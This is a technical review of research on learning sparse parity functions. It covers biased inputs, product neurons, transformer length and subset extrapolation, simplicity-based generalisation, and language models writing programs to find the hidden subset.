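Changing the input distribution can make the task easier, even without any knowledge of S. If each bit is 1 with probability q ≠ 1/2, then in the ±1 notation each bit averages μ = 1 − 2q. The parity of a set D of positions then averages μ^|D|, which is no longer zero. Different parities are therefore correlated, and the first step of the hardness argument fails.

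The label averages μ^(k−1) when a relevant bit is 0 and −μ^(k−1) when it is 1. An irrelevant bit's value doesn't affect the label's average, which is μᵏ in both cases.

Suppose each bit is independently 1 with probability q = 1/4, and the label is the parity of k = 3 relevant bits. The label is then 1 in 62.5% of strings where a given relevant bit is 1, and in 37.5% of strings where that bit is 0. For an irrelevant bit, the label is 1 in 43.75% of strings whether the bit is 1 or 0. Because of this difference, a learner can find S, the set of relevant positions, by checking one position at a time.

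The table gives the approximate number of examples this takes for n = 100, using the same rule as the majority-vote table.

| Share of 1s | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | no signal | no signal |
| 25% | 1,300 | 22 million |
| 5% | 180 | 1,900 |

Each extra relevant bit multiplies the signal by μ, so the signal is weak when k is large and the bias is small.

The learner needs labels for strings with few 1s, and it cannot practically select them from uniformly random data because only about one random 100-bit string in 3.5 million has 25 or fewer 1s. Combining examples, as Gregory Valiant's algorithm does, creates only a slight bias.

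Some changes to the inputs do depend on S. In Amit Daniely and Eran Malach's *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020), the data include strings whose relevant bits are all equal. If k is odd, the label equals each relevant bit. The first gradient is then large for relevant bits and very small for the others, but only someone who knows S could construct these strings.

Even if an ordinary network finds S, it may compute the wrong function on typical strings, where about half the bits are 1, because it sees almost none of them when it trains only on strings with few 1s. Elisabetta Cornacchia and Elchanan Mossel have analysed one remedy, a curriculum that starts with sparse strings and moves on to uniformly random ones. Another is to build the parity calculation into the network.

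### Neurons that multiply

Larue, Dufrène and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High-Dimensional Parity Functions with Product Networks using Gradient Descent*, replace the usual weighted sum with a product. With bits written as 0 and 1, their neuron outputs

½·(1 − the product of (1 − 2wᵢxᵢ) over all positions i)

A position with weight 0 contributes a factor of 1, so it has no effect. A position with weight 1 flips the sign of the product when its bit is 1. If the weights are 1 on S and 0 elsewhere, the output equals the parity of the bits in S for every string.

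If a string has a single 1, at position i, the neuron's output is wᵢ, and the label is 1 if i belongs to S and 0 otherwise. The error depends only on that weight, so gradient descent moves it directly towards the right value.

Larue and colleagues set each bit to 1 with probability 1/n. About 37% of the strings then have exactly one 1, another 37% have none, and the rest have two or more. They proved that, however many bits are relevant, the weights settle close to their correct values when n is at least 18 and the starting weights and step sizes are suitable, and that the remaining error shrinks as n grows.

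The experiments used strings of up to 100,000 bits, with half of the bits relevant. Training was fastest when the strings had slightly more than two 1s on average. When the average was above about seven, training made little progress in 25,000 steps.

A comparison on 16-bit strings shows why the method needs both changes. The product neuron had 16 weights, while the ordinary network had about 300,000 parameters.

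| Training strings | Product neuron | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly 0s | Correct on all 65,536 strings after seeing fewer than 2% of them | Near 50% until it had seen a large share of them |
| Uniformly random | Learned more slowly than the ordinary network | Learned only after seeing practically every string |

The sparse strings make S easy to find, and the product extends the rule to strings with many 1s. Designing the neuron requires knowing that the rule is a parity, but not which one.

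The record length of 100,000 bits is less impressive than it sounds, because the label of a string with a single 1 shows whether that 1's position is relevant. A program that recorded only the labels of those strings would need about 3.3 million examples on average to cover all 100,000 positions. The experiment allowed up to a billion examples, in a million steps of 1,000 each. The product neuron's advantage over such a program is that it can be part of a larger network and train by gradient descent along with the other layers.

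Larue and colleagues developed the method for error-correcting codes, where sparse inputs occur naturally. A decoder uses parity checks to find the bits that a noisy channel has flipped. A typical 5G code has blocks of about 8,000 bits, but each check covers only about ten. Even if the channel flips one bit in ten, each check contains about one error on average, so the decoder's training data are sparse enough for the method to work.

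## Extrapolating to more relevant bits

In most of the experiments so far, the test strings had the same length and the same relevant bits as the training strings. There are three harder tests, shown here with small numbers.

| Test | Training | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Longer strings (extrapolation in n) | 20 bits, S = {3, 7, 12} | 40 bits, S = {3, 7, 12} |
| New subsets | 20 bits, many subsets of three positions | 20 bits, other subsets of three positions |
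| Larger subsets (extrapolation in k) | 20 bits, many subsets of up to three positions | 20 bits, subsets of four or more positions |

A program that has found S also works on longer strings, because it still reads positions 3, 7 and 12. A perceptron has one weight for each input position, so it cannot accept longer strings. A transformer can, but it may not handle the extra positions correctly.

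### Why one hidden subset is not enough

Extrapolation in k makes no sense if the learner has seen only one hidden subset. Suppose n = 4 and S = {1, 3}, as in the earlier example, and the learner has found S. The string 1011 then has the label 0. The label becomes 1 if the tester adds position 4 to the subset, but stays 0 if the tester adds position 2. The training data contain no information about which position the tester will add.

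The score also wouldn't distinguish a learner that has found {1, 3} and keeps using it from one that has learned nothing, because both would score 50% on labels from {1, 3, 4}.

Testing new or larger subsets therefore requires a family of tasks, and the input has to indicate which bits are relevant in each. It can mark those bits directly, or it can include labelled examples from which the learner has to work out the subset. Full parity needs no such indication because every bit is relevant, so a longer string has more relevant bits.

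### Longer strings with marked bits

*The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* puts a number from 1 to 20 before each bit, and the bit counts toward the parity only if that number is 10 or less. In the sequence 7 **1** 15 **0** 3 **1** 18 **1**, with the bits in bold, only the first and third bits count, because they follow 7 and 3. Both are 1, so the label is 0.

The researchers trained five transformers, with a limit of 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 relevant bits. The training strings had 10 to 25 bits, or 20 to 50 tokens including the marks. The test strings had up to 250 bits, of which 4 to 16 were relevant. Every string has its own marks, so the test combines longer strings with new subsets of relevant bits.

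Large position numbers would normally be new to the model at test time. To avoid this, the researchers split each training sequence in two and gave the parts position numbers with random gaps, as if they came from a much longer sequence.

| Relevant bits in the test | Accuracy at training lengths | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|
| Within a training limit of 4, 6 or 8 | Near-perfect | Near-perfect up to 250 bits |
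| Within a training limit of 10 or 12 | Near-perfect | Worse for larger k |
| Above the training limit | Falls rapidly | Falls rapidly |

The models with low limits could handle strings ten times as long as those in training, but no model did well with more relevant bits than it had trained on, even on strings of familiar length. The researchers trained only one model per limit, so the exact accuracies are uncertain, but all five models showed the same pattern.

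The drop just above the limit is surprising because a model could in principle count the relevant 1s and remember which counts are odd. With a training limit of 8, about 99% of test strings with 10 relevant bits contain at most 8 relevant 1s, so nearly all their counts would have appeared in training. The drop may occur because attention computes averages. Two 1s among 8 relevant bits give an average of 0.25, but two among 10 give 0.2, so a count seen in training can produce a different average when there are more relevant bits.

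### Why a small, fixed k helps with length

The same paper proves that length generalisation is possible when the answer depends on a fixed number k of tokens and all the others are random background. The proof uses an idealised form of attention, which scores every group of k tokens and averages the groups' answers, weighted by score.

1. The model considers only groups that fit in a window of fixed size, and it ignores where in the sequence the window lies.
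2. To do well on short sequences, it has to score the right group above groups of background tokens.
3. A longer sequence has more windows, but each looks like a window from a short sequence. The same scores therefore still pick out the right group.

If the relevant group is about equally likely to lie anywhere, the theorem limits the error on long sequences to L²·M³·δ, where L and M are the training and test lengths and δ is the error of the best rule available to the model. The limit is zero if that rule is exactly right. Otherwise, for training sequences of 50 tokens and test sequences of 500, the limit is about 3 × 10¹¹ times δ, so the guarantee is useful only if δ is extremely small.

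The theorem doesn't strictly cover the experiment, where the marked bits can be far apart. The researchers conjecture that the gaps in the position numbers make up for this. The theorem also can't apply to larger subsets, because the idealised model scores groups of exactly k tokens, with the same k in training and testing.

### New subsets from worked examples

In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) indicate the subset with examples instead of marks. Their transformer receives a series of strings, all labeled using the same subset, and has to label a new string. They train it on many subsets, then test it on others of the same size.

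With n = 10 and k = 2, there are 45 subsets. The transformer did little better than chance on unseen subsets when the examples included only final labels, no matter how many subsets it had trained on. It was almost always right when the examples also included the running parities.

This is because the running parities split each task into familiar parts. D is the number of choices at each step, and T is the number of steps. For sparse parity, D is n and T is k.

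1. Each step combines the previous result with one bit, so there are n possible operations per step.
2. A randomly chosen training subset shows the learner one operation at each step.
3. After m training subsets, the chance that a particular operation has never occurred at a particular step is (1 − 1/n)ᵐ. With m = n·ln(100nk), this is at most 1/(100nk).
4. There are n·k combinations of operation and step, so the chance that any of them is missing is at most 1%.
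5. An unseen subset is then a new combination of operations that the learner has already seen.

About D log D training tasks can therefore be enough for all Dᵀ combinations. For n = 15 and k = 7, the theorem guarantees success at least 98% of the time with 139 training subsets, unlimited examples of each, and 92 examples of the new subset. There are only 6,435 different subsets in this case. Dᵀ is 171 million because it counts different orders separately and allows repeats.

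Ordinary transformers came close to this in practice. With n = 15, training on about 122 subsets gave more than 95% accuracy on unseen ones for every k from 3 to 7. The result is most impressive at k = 7, where 122 is about 2% of all the subsets, compared with more than a quarter at k = 3. The researchers could also read the relevant positions from the model's internal activity with 91% to 100% accuracy, which suggests that the model identifies a position at each step and then uses that bit.

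The argument does not extend to larger k. The theorem treats each step separately, and if the test subsets have one more position than the training subsets, training includes none of the last step's operations. A learner could still succeed if it treated every step the same way. The experiments kept k fixed, so they did not test this directly, but one of them suggests that transformers do not.

In that experiment, with n = 10 and k = 3, Abedsoltan and colleagues removed every training task that had position 5 as its second relevant position, but kept tasks that had it as the first or third. The transformer was only 45.6% accurate on the removed tasks. When they instead removed every task that contained both position 4 and position 6, it was 96.2% accurate on the removed tasks. The transformer could combine familiar operations in new ways, but it could not apply an operation at a step where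 it had never seen that operation used.

### More 1s than in training

The first well-known failures of this kind involved full parity. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned four Google language models with 244 million to 64 billion parameters. The models learned to compute parity for strings of up to about 20 bits, but their accuracy fell on longer strings, and the largest model did hardly better than the smallest.

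Longer strings also tend to contain more 1s. To test the effect of the number of 1s alone, the researchers fixed the length at 30 bits and trained a model on strings with 10 to 20 ones. Its accuracy was 100% on new strings in that range, but on average no better than chance on strings with fewer or more 1s. Accuracy was 0% for some counts and nearly 100% for others, because the model gave the same answer to almost every string with very few or very many 1s.

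Anil and colleagues conclude that the model counts the ones and has learned an answer for each count, but no rule for new counts. An ordinary test on uniformly random 30-bit strings would not have revealed this, because about 96% of them have between 10 and 20 ones, so the model would have scored about 98%.

Fine-tuning on the running parities did not solve the problem. On long strings, the models made mistakes even in the early steps, which suggests they were reading the wrong bits. Prompting worked better. Given a few worked examples about people flipping a coin, a model with 128 billion parameters and no fine-tuning could track up to 20 flips with accuracy well above chance.

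*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) later improved the written steps by also recording the position of the bit used in each one. A transformer trained on strings of up to 30 bits could then handle longer ones, although its success at lengths such as 55 bits depended on the random starting weights.

*The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* gives each written step the same position number as the input bits it uses. The researchers trained on 5 to 20 bits, tested on up to 100, and had each step combine one to four new bits, depending on the experiment. Steps that combined fewer bits extrapolated better, even though they made the chain longer and an answer counted as correct only if every step was right. Each step depends on the same small number of tokens however long the string is, even though the number of relevant bits in full parity grows with the string.

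Parity on longer strings remains a standard example of a task that transformers fail without written steps. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) uses it as a test because the rule is very simple but transformers have trouble extending it.

### Why each new count is a separate case

*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for these failures using C-RASP, a small formal language that describes rules by counting tokens and comparing the counts. According to a hypothesis with strong experimental support, transformers extrapolate to longer inputs on exactly those tasks that have a C-RASP formula.

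Full parity has no such formula, but parity on inputs with a limited number of 1s does. Transformers still fail on the limited version when the limit is as low as 50, which seems to contradict the hypothesis.

The researchers point to the length of the parity formula, which for a limit of 50 has to list every even count from 0 to 50. They prove that the number of training examples needed for extrapolation is at most exponential in the formula's length, so for parity the bound is exponential in the limit. Checking whether a string has more than 50 ones takes a single comparison, so for this task the bound grows only polynomially with the limit. In their experiments, transformers extrapolated almost perfectly on this counting task but failed on parity at moderate limits.

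The result is only an upper bound, so it does not prove that parity needs exponentially many examples, but it is consistent with what Anil and colleagues saw. A model that has learned a list of counts has no entry for counts above the limit, so it has no basis for an answer when more relevant bits produce such a count.

### Does simplicity justify extrapolation?

One argument for expecting extrapolation is that a learner should prefer the simplest rule that fits its data, and simple rules tend to hold in new conditions. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) makes a version of this argument precise by treating a rule as simpler when it depends on fewer input features.

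The theorem assumes that the true rule and the learned rule each depend on at most k of n features. Given a number of examples that grows with k log n, as in the counting argument, any such rule that fits the training data is also accurate on test data, provided the features used by either rule are distributed as they were in training. All other features can change in any way. A second theorem allows the distributions to differ as long as they overlap. If the relevant situations were at least a tenth as common in training as in the test, roughly ten times as many examples are enough.

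This supports extrapolation to longer strings, whose extra positions we can treat as bits that were always 0 in training. If S = {3, 7, 12} and bit 25 was always 0, the subset {3, 7, 12, 25} fits the data equally well but has one more position. A learner that prefers smaller subsets chooses {3, 7, 12}, so its answers stay correct when bit 25 starts to vary.

However, the choice depends on how the data are written. If the input gives the XOR of bits 3 and 25 in place of bit 3, the true rule depends on four features and the wrong one on three. Aaronson and colleagues start from a philosophical version of this problem, Nelson Goodman's 1946 puzzle about the word "grue", which means green until some future date and blue afterwards. For people who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", "green" would be the more complicated word, though it seems simpler to us. The theorem assumes that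 the world comes with distinguished features, such as separate channels for sight and sound.

Aaronson and colleagues also tested sparsity on US census data. They trained models to predict whether people in California earned more than $50,000, then tested them on people in Texas. A model with about 100 features reached 86.8% balanced accuracy in Texas, while one with about 700 reached 77.3%, although both scored nearly 88% on new data from California. The researchers describe this link between sparsity and accuracy in Texas as an association, because nobody knows which features the true rule depends on.

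For larger subsets, the same preference leads to the wrong answer. Suppose that a learner receives the marked bits as a list of eight places, with unused places set to 0, and that no training example has more than four marked bits. Two rules fit the data:

- Take the parity of all eight places.
- Take the parity of the first four places and ignore the rest.

The second rule depends on fewer features, so a learner that prefers sparse rules will choose it. With five marked bits, the learner will be right half the time. The theorem gives no guarantee here, because the true rule uses a fifth place that never varied in training, so the two distributions do not overlap on it.

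*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that no learner can avoid this problem in general. Averaged over all the functions that agree with the training data, every learner does equally well on the larger inputs. To succeed, a learner must assume something about how the new dimensions affect the label.

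They also study gradient descent in several simplified models, where it leads to the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the data. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) had already described this tendency. In the ±1 notation, the parity of four places has degree 4 and the parity of eight has degree 8, so these models also don't use the new places. The architecture can change which functions count as low-degree, and a model extrapolates correctly only if the resulting bias happens to suit the task.

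Including a few larger examples in training may help a lot. Chen, Yang and colleagues cite experiments on arithmetic in which a tiny share of long training examples greatly improved results on long inputs. In the list of eight places, a single example with five marked bits, where the fifth marked bit is 1, would rule out the parity of the first four.

Simplicity can also mean the length of the shortest description. This reverses the ranking, because "take the parity of every marked bit" is shorter than "take the parity of the first four marked bits and ignore the others". A learner that searches for short programs would therefore tend to extrapolate correctly to larger subsets, while a learner that prefers few features learns the wrong rule from the same training data.

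## What happens when language models are given the task

A large language model can search for short programs, because it can write them. People can also train it on labelled strings, or show it the strings in a prompt and ask for the next label. In *LLM-ERM* (2025), Singhal, Malach and colleagues compared these approaches on parities with 3 and 10 relevant bits. They revised the study in February 2026 as *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*. ERM is empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the data.

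The table gives test accuracies across strings of 20, 25, 30, 50 and 100 bits.

| Approach | Model | Labelled examples | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Qwen3-1.7B design | 200 | 49.7–50.5% | 49.1–50.6% |
| Fine-tuning | Three pretrained models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters | 200 | 48.6–53.3% | 49.2–51.1% |
| Examples in the prompt | Three models of 30 to 33 billion parameters | 200 | about 50% | about 50% |
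| Training from scratch on more data | Model of 75 million parameters | 100,000 | not tested | 49.2–53.9% |
| Writing programs | GPT-5 | 200 | 100% | 100% |

### The models that predicted labels

For the first approach, the researchers used the design of Qwen3-1.7B, an open language model, but not its learned weights. They cut its vocabulary to three tokens and made it output a single number, which left about 1.4 billion parameters. They trained it on the 200 examples 200 times in batches of 20, for a total of 2,000 steps. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, fell from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶. The model labelled every training string correctly, but only about half of 10,000 new ones.

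On 10-bit parity, two other designs of similar size also stayed at chance. The Qwen design stayed at chance with batches of 10 to 200 examples, and with learning rates from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to 8.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.2-1B and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, adjusting either the whole model or only its top 2, 4 or 8 layers. They trained for 1,000 passes through the data and tried a grid of learning rates and batch sizes. The best of the 60 results for 3-bit parity was 53.3% accuracy, at n = 30. By direct calculation, copying the label of the most similar of 200 stored strings gives about 54% at that length, so the result is not a sign that the model had begun to find S.

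The third approach left the models' weights unchanged. Each prompt contained all 200 labelled strings and one new string, and the model had to label the new one. The researchers tested only 100 new strings per setting, so each score has a typical error of five percentage points. The models could write at most 1,024 tokens, which left little room for intermediate steps. Gaussian elimination on n unknowns produces about n³/6 new digits, or about 1,300 for n = 20.

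The 75-million-parameter model, which memorised 100,000 examples, reached its highest score, 53.9%, at n = 20. Memorising alone would give about the same score, because 100,000 random draws include about 9% of the 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, and labelling those correctly while guessing the rest gives 54.5%. At n = 100, where test strings almost never repeat training strings, the model's accuracy stayed between 49% and 51% for every training set from 10 to 100,000 examples.

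### Proposing programs and checking them

Singhal and colleagues call their own method propose-and-verify. It works as follows:

1. Divide the 200 examples into two sets of 100.
2. Put the first set in a prompt that asks GPT-5 for a concise Python function that reproduces the labels. The prompt rules out trainable models.
3. Run the function on both sets, and discard it if it fails to return a label for any string.
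4. Stop if the function makes no mistakes on the second set. Otherwise send the same prompt again, without telling the model what went wrong, up to a total of five times.
5. If no function is perfect, keep the one with the fewest mistakes on the second set.

No gradients are involved, and the final result is a program that people can read.

The method is a shortcut for an exhaustive search through all programs in order of length. A Python function that adds up ten listed positions takes about 60 characters, and there are about 10¹²⁶ strings of that length. The paper cites a general guarantee for exhaustive search, which limits the error to an amount proportional to the program's length divided by the number of examples. For a 60-character program and 200 examples, that limit is above 100%, so it gives no information. The earlier count of subsets, which gave 54 examples for n = 100 and k =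 10, is much more useful.

The second set of examples rules out programs that fit the first set by luck. A wrong parity matches all 100 new labels with probability 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so one is very unlikely to pass even after many attempts.

Everything therefore depends on how often the model proposes the right program. If p is the probability that a single call does so, a theorem in the paper requires this many calls to succeed with probability 1 − δ:

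log(δ/2) / log(1 − p)

Five calls are enough for 95% confidence if p is at least about 52%. A model that guessed subsets at random would need about 64 trillion calls for n = 100 and k = 10. Only the experiment, not the theorem, shows that p is high for a particular task. For parities, GPT-5 found a correct program within the permitted calls at every length.

### How GPT-5 may have found the positions

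The researchers recorded GPT-5's reasoning on one 10-bit parity problem with 100 example strings of 50 bits each. The model first tried simple rules, then treated the examples as linear equations over the two-element field, and finally named the ten relevant positions. With 100 random equations in 50 unknowns, the solution is almost certainly unique, so Gaussian elimination is the right method.

The paper also suggests that a model may simulate the method of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman. That method is designed for data in which some labels are wrong, and with 100 correct labels it has no advantage over elimination.

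The recorded run comes from the ChatGPT website, where GPT-5 can run Python. The scored programs came from OpenAI's programming interface, where a developer has to switch that tool on, and the paper does not state whether the researchers did. The run therefore does not show how GPT-5 produced the scores in the table.

This matters because elimination takes a lot of arithmetic. The researchers limited each call to 20,000 tokens, which on OpenAI's interface includes the model's reasoning. The table shows how many tokens elimination would need if the model wrote down every new digit, at three digits per token.

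| n | New digits | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,300 | 400 |
| 50 | 21,000 | 7,000 |
| 100 | 167,000 | 56,000 |

A model could do this in writing for n = 20 and perhaps for n = 50, but not for n = 100. So GPT-5 either ran code for n = 100 or found a shortcut.

At n = 100 and k = 10, GPT-5 also succeeded when the researchers gave it only 100 examples, half of them in the prompt. Fifty examples are usually enough to determine S, but 50 equations in 100 unknowns have at least 2⁵⁰ solutions, so ordinary elimination does not identify S.

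The choice of S may explain this success. The researchers used one random seed to choose the ten relevant positions for every string length. If the seed gave the same positions each time, all ten are among the first 20. A program that eliminates from left to right and sets undetermined unknowns to 0 would then return exactly S, even from 50 equations.

If the positions were instead spread over the whole string, all ten would lie in the first half only about once in 1,700 draws. Matching two halves of S would still work, but it requires a computer to go through 75 million subsets of five positions. So either the task was easier than it looks, or GPT-5 ran code. Choosing new random positions at each length and logging any code the model runs would settle the question.

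### Strings longer than those in training

In a separate test, Singhal and colleagues used 200 10-bit examples and then tested on strings of up to 100 bits. GPT-5's program for 3-bit parity was correct at every length. The accuracy of the network trained from scratch fell to about 50% on the longer strings. Its accuracy at 10 bits is hard to interpret because 200 random draws include about 18% of all 1,024 strings.

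That test covers only extrapolation in n, but two other tasks in the study come closer to extrapolation in k. In full parity, a longer string has more relevant bits, and the researchers found that GPT-5's programs worked at any length. In first-half parity, where the label depends on the first n/2 bits, the programs were perfect at the length they were written for, but the researchers do not list them as independent of length. This is probably because "the first ten bits" and "the first half" give the same labels when every example has 20 bits. A preference for short programs helps only if the shortest program that fits the examples is the one the tester intended.

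### Why the trained models failed

We would expect the failures at k = 10 from theory. At n = 100, a learner that uses only averages needs roughly 17 trillion examples. Even at about n = 20, where there are only some 185,000 subsets, the signal is tiny. The majority-vote calculation for n = 21 shows that separating the relevant bits in one neuron's first gradient takes about 45 billion examples. The study's own theorem does not explain the failures, because at the 16-bit precision used in training its bound is only about 63 examples for n = 100.

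With the same settings, the 75-million-parameter model scored 99.9% on another rule at n = 20, so it was not simply badly trained. That rule combines each bit with its neighbours and takes the parity of the results. The model failed on the same rule at n = 25, and the researchers do not explain the difference.

For k = 3 and n = 20, the lower bounds are too small to explain anything, and much smaller networks solve the problem. The most useful comparison is in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, where Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a small feedforward network on 140 examples. The table compares their results with others on small parities.

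| Learner | n | k | Examples | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, Bhattamishra and colleagues | 10 | 2 | 140 | 100% |
| Small network, Bhattamishra and colleagues | 20 | 3 | 140 | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B design from scratch, Singhal and colleagues | 20 | 3 | 200 | 49.8% |
| Fine-tuned models, Singhal and colleagues | 20 | 3 | 200 | 48.6–50.9% |
| Small network, Sutro Group | 20 | 3 | 500 or 10,000 (the group gives both) | 99–100% |
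| Ordinary network, *Grokking Can Be Steered* | 20 | 3 | about 2,000 | 100% |

The simplest explanation is too little data. A small network also stayed at chance with 140 examples, and the successes at this size used at least 500. For n = 20 and k = 3, a well-chosen neuron's first gradient differs by about 0.011 between relevant and irrelevant bits. With 200 examples, the typical sampling error is 0.026, more than twice that difference. A network can still succeed by combining these weak signals across many neurons and steps.

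The learning rate and the length of training may also have contributed to the failure. The researchers varied the learning rate when training the model from scratch on 10-bit parity, but not on 3-bit parity. They tuned the learning rate for fine-tuning, which also failed, so a badly chosen rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Training lasted 2,000 steps, which left little time for grokking.

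The transformer architecture itself is a less likely cause of the failure, because transformers in the earlier work by Bhattamishra and others learned a 4-bit parity on 40-bit strings when trained on larger datasets.

Singhal and colleagues describe the failures as a fundamental limitation of training by SGD. Their evidence is much stronger at k = 10 than at k = 3, since they trained no model on more than 200 examples of a 3-bit parity. Training the same Qwen design on 2,000 or 10,000 examples at n = 20 would show whether it can learn 3-bit parity from more data.

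### Learning a subset from the prompt

The models that received their examples in a prompt were not trained for this task. Earlier studies trained models specifically to learn from prompts (in-context learning).

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained several kinds of network on sequences of 140 labeled strings, drawing a new subset S for each sequence. The network had to predict each label from the examples before it, so to do well it had to learn a method for finding a new S each time. They trained on parities for up to 500,000 steps.

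| Method | n = 10, k = 2 | n = 20, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 53.7% | 49.1% |
| LSTM | 51.1% | 50.0% |
| Hyena, a network based on long convolutions | 52.0% | 47.6% |
| Copying the most similar string's label | 81.7% | 55.3% |

At n = 10, the transformer did much worse than simply copying the label of the nearest neighbour. When the same researchers trained a transformer on strings labelled by that rule, it reached 100%. A transformer could therefore have scored about 80% on the small parity problem by copying, but it did not learn to do so. Its gradients fell almost to zero after a few training steps and stayed there.

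The researchers do not settle on a reason. They note that elimination is hard to carry out in parallel, which is how a transformer processes a prompt. This cannot be the main obstacle at n = 10 and k = 2, because a network could check all 45 subsets in parallel. Their comparison across tasks offers a better clue, since the networks did best on classes of functions that are strongly correlated with each other, and parities are uncorrelated.

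When the prompt instead began with examples chosen to reveal S, the transformer labelled the remaining strings perfectly. For S = {3, 7, 12}, these examples are three strings that each have a single 1, at position 3, 7 or 12. Much like the models that receive marked positions, the transformer could apply a subset once the examples revealed it.

Architecture also made a difference. *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2024) compared a transformer with Mamba on the same task, with n = 10, k = 2 and 140 examples. Mamba is a network that reads its input in order and keeps a running summary, and each new item affects how it updates that summary. The transformer did no better than chance, while Mamba learned the task. A hybrid of the two that begins with a Mamba layer also learned it. Reading in order is not enough by itself, since the LSTM also does that and failed.

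These networks had seen every subset during training. Park and colleagues trained on 64 prompts at each of 500,000 steps, or 32 million prompts, so each of the 45 subsets occurred about 700,000 times. Mamba therefore learned to recognise which of 45 known rules was in use. Abedsoltan and colleagues held some subsets back for testing, and without the running parities, their transformer did little better than chance on them.

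Bhattamishra and colleagues also tested existing language models, including GPT-4, on parities without further training. The strings had 5, 7 or 15 bits, the subsets could be any size, and the models had to answer immediately with a single label. They did better than chance, and about as well as copying the label of the most similar string in the prompt. Copying often works on 5-bit strings because there are only 32 of them, so after 45 examples, about three quarters of the strings tested will have already appeared in the prompt.

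The models may have been copying labels from similar examples. In GPT-2, the researchers found 8 to 10 attention heads that find the earlier string most similar to the current one and attend to its label. Copying stops working as n and k grow, which fits the scores near 50% that Singhal and colleagues found with much longer prompts. All these models date from 2025 or earlier and had little or no room to reason, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

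### Familiar rules, unfamiliar rules and wrong labels

GPT-5's success does not contradict any hardness theorem, because the labels were correct and GPT-5 could read every example individually.

The study also does not show that writing programs made the difference. GPT-5 was more capable than the models that predicted labels from a prompt, had 20,000 tokens to work with instead of 1,024, and had to find a rule rather than label a string. Asking GPT-5 for labels, or asking the 30-billion-parameter models for programs, would separate these effects.

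GPT-5 had also been trained on text about parity and elimination, which many textbooks cover, and in the recorded run on full parity it proposed the correct rule almost immediately. The network trained from scratch did not have this advantage. Sparse parity is a fair test of whether a model can recognise a well-known kind of problem and apply the standard solution, but a weaker test of whether it can discover something new.

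The study's other tasks give some idea of how GPT-5 does with less familiar rules. The neighbour-combining rule is simpler than it looks because most of its terms cancel. The label is 1 exactly when the number of places where a 1 directly follows a 0, plus the last bit, is odd. In the recorded run on this task, GPT-5 tried features such as the end bits and the parity of "01" pairs until a combination fitted. It found a correct program at every length, but at n = 100 it took 27 attempts instead of the usual maximum of five.

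It did worse at recognising balanced brackets, with each bracket written as two bits. Its programs scored between 77% and 91%, so they captured only part of the rule.

The clearest failure involved SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 random-looking bits. The label was the parity of those bits, and GPT-5 scored between 49.9% and 50.4%. A correct program is quick to check, and it is short because Python includes SHA-256. But it is hard to think of, because nothing in the labels points to SHA-256. Propose-and-verify can find only rules that the model has some reason to propose.

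A better test of discovery would keep the hidden subset but change the rule. For example, the label could be 1 when the number of 1s among the ten relevant bits leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 after division by 4. This rule is almost as short as parity, and about as many examples are needed to determine S. But it involves products of pairs of bits, so solving it as a system of linear equations at n = 100 would involve 5,050 unknowns and require about that many examples.

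Including wrong labels would change what the task tests, because elimination fails when some labels are wrong. Checking a program against the labels would still work, since at a noise rate of 0.1 a correct program makes about 10 mistakes on 100 labels, while a wrong parity makes about 50. The rule for stopping early would have to change, because even a correct program would almost never match all 100 labels.

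How much a success would reveal depends on n, k and the noise rate:

- **n = 100, k = 3, noise rate 0.1.** Enumeration is quick at this size, so a model that can run code would only have to choose it.
- **n = 100, k = 10, noise rate 0.1.** Given 2,000 examples, repeated elimination takes roughly 170,000 batches, or about three minutes of computing. A model would have to realise that plain elimination fails and find a way round it.
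- **n = 1,000, k = 20, noise rate 0.25.** About a thousand examples still determine S, but every known method would take far too long. A model that reliably solved such cases would have found a new algorithm.
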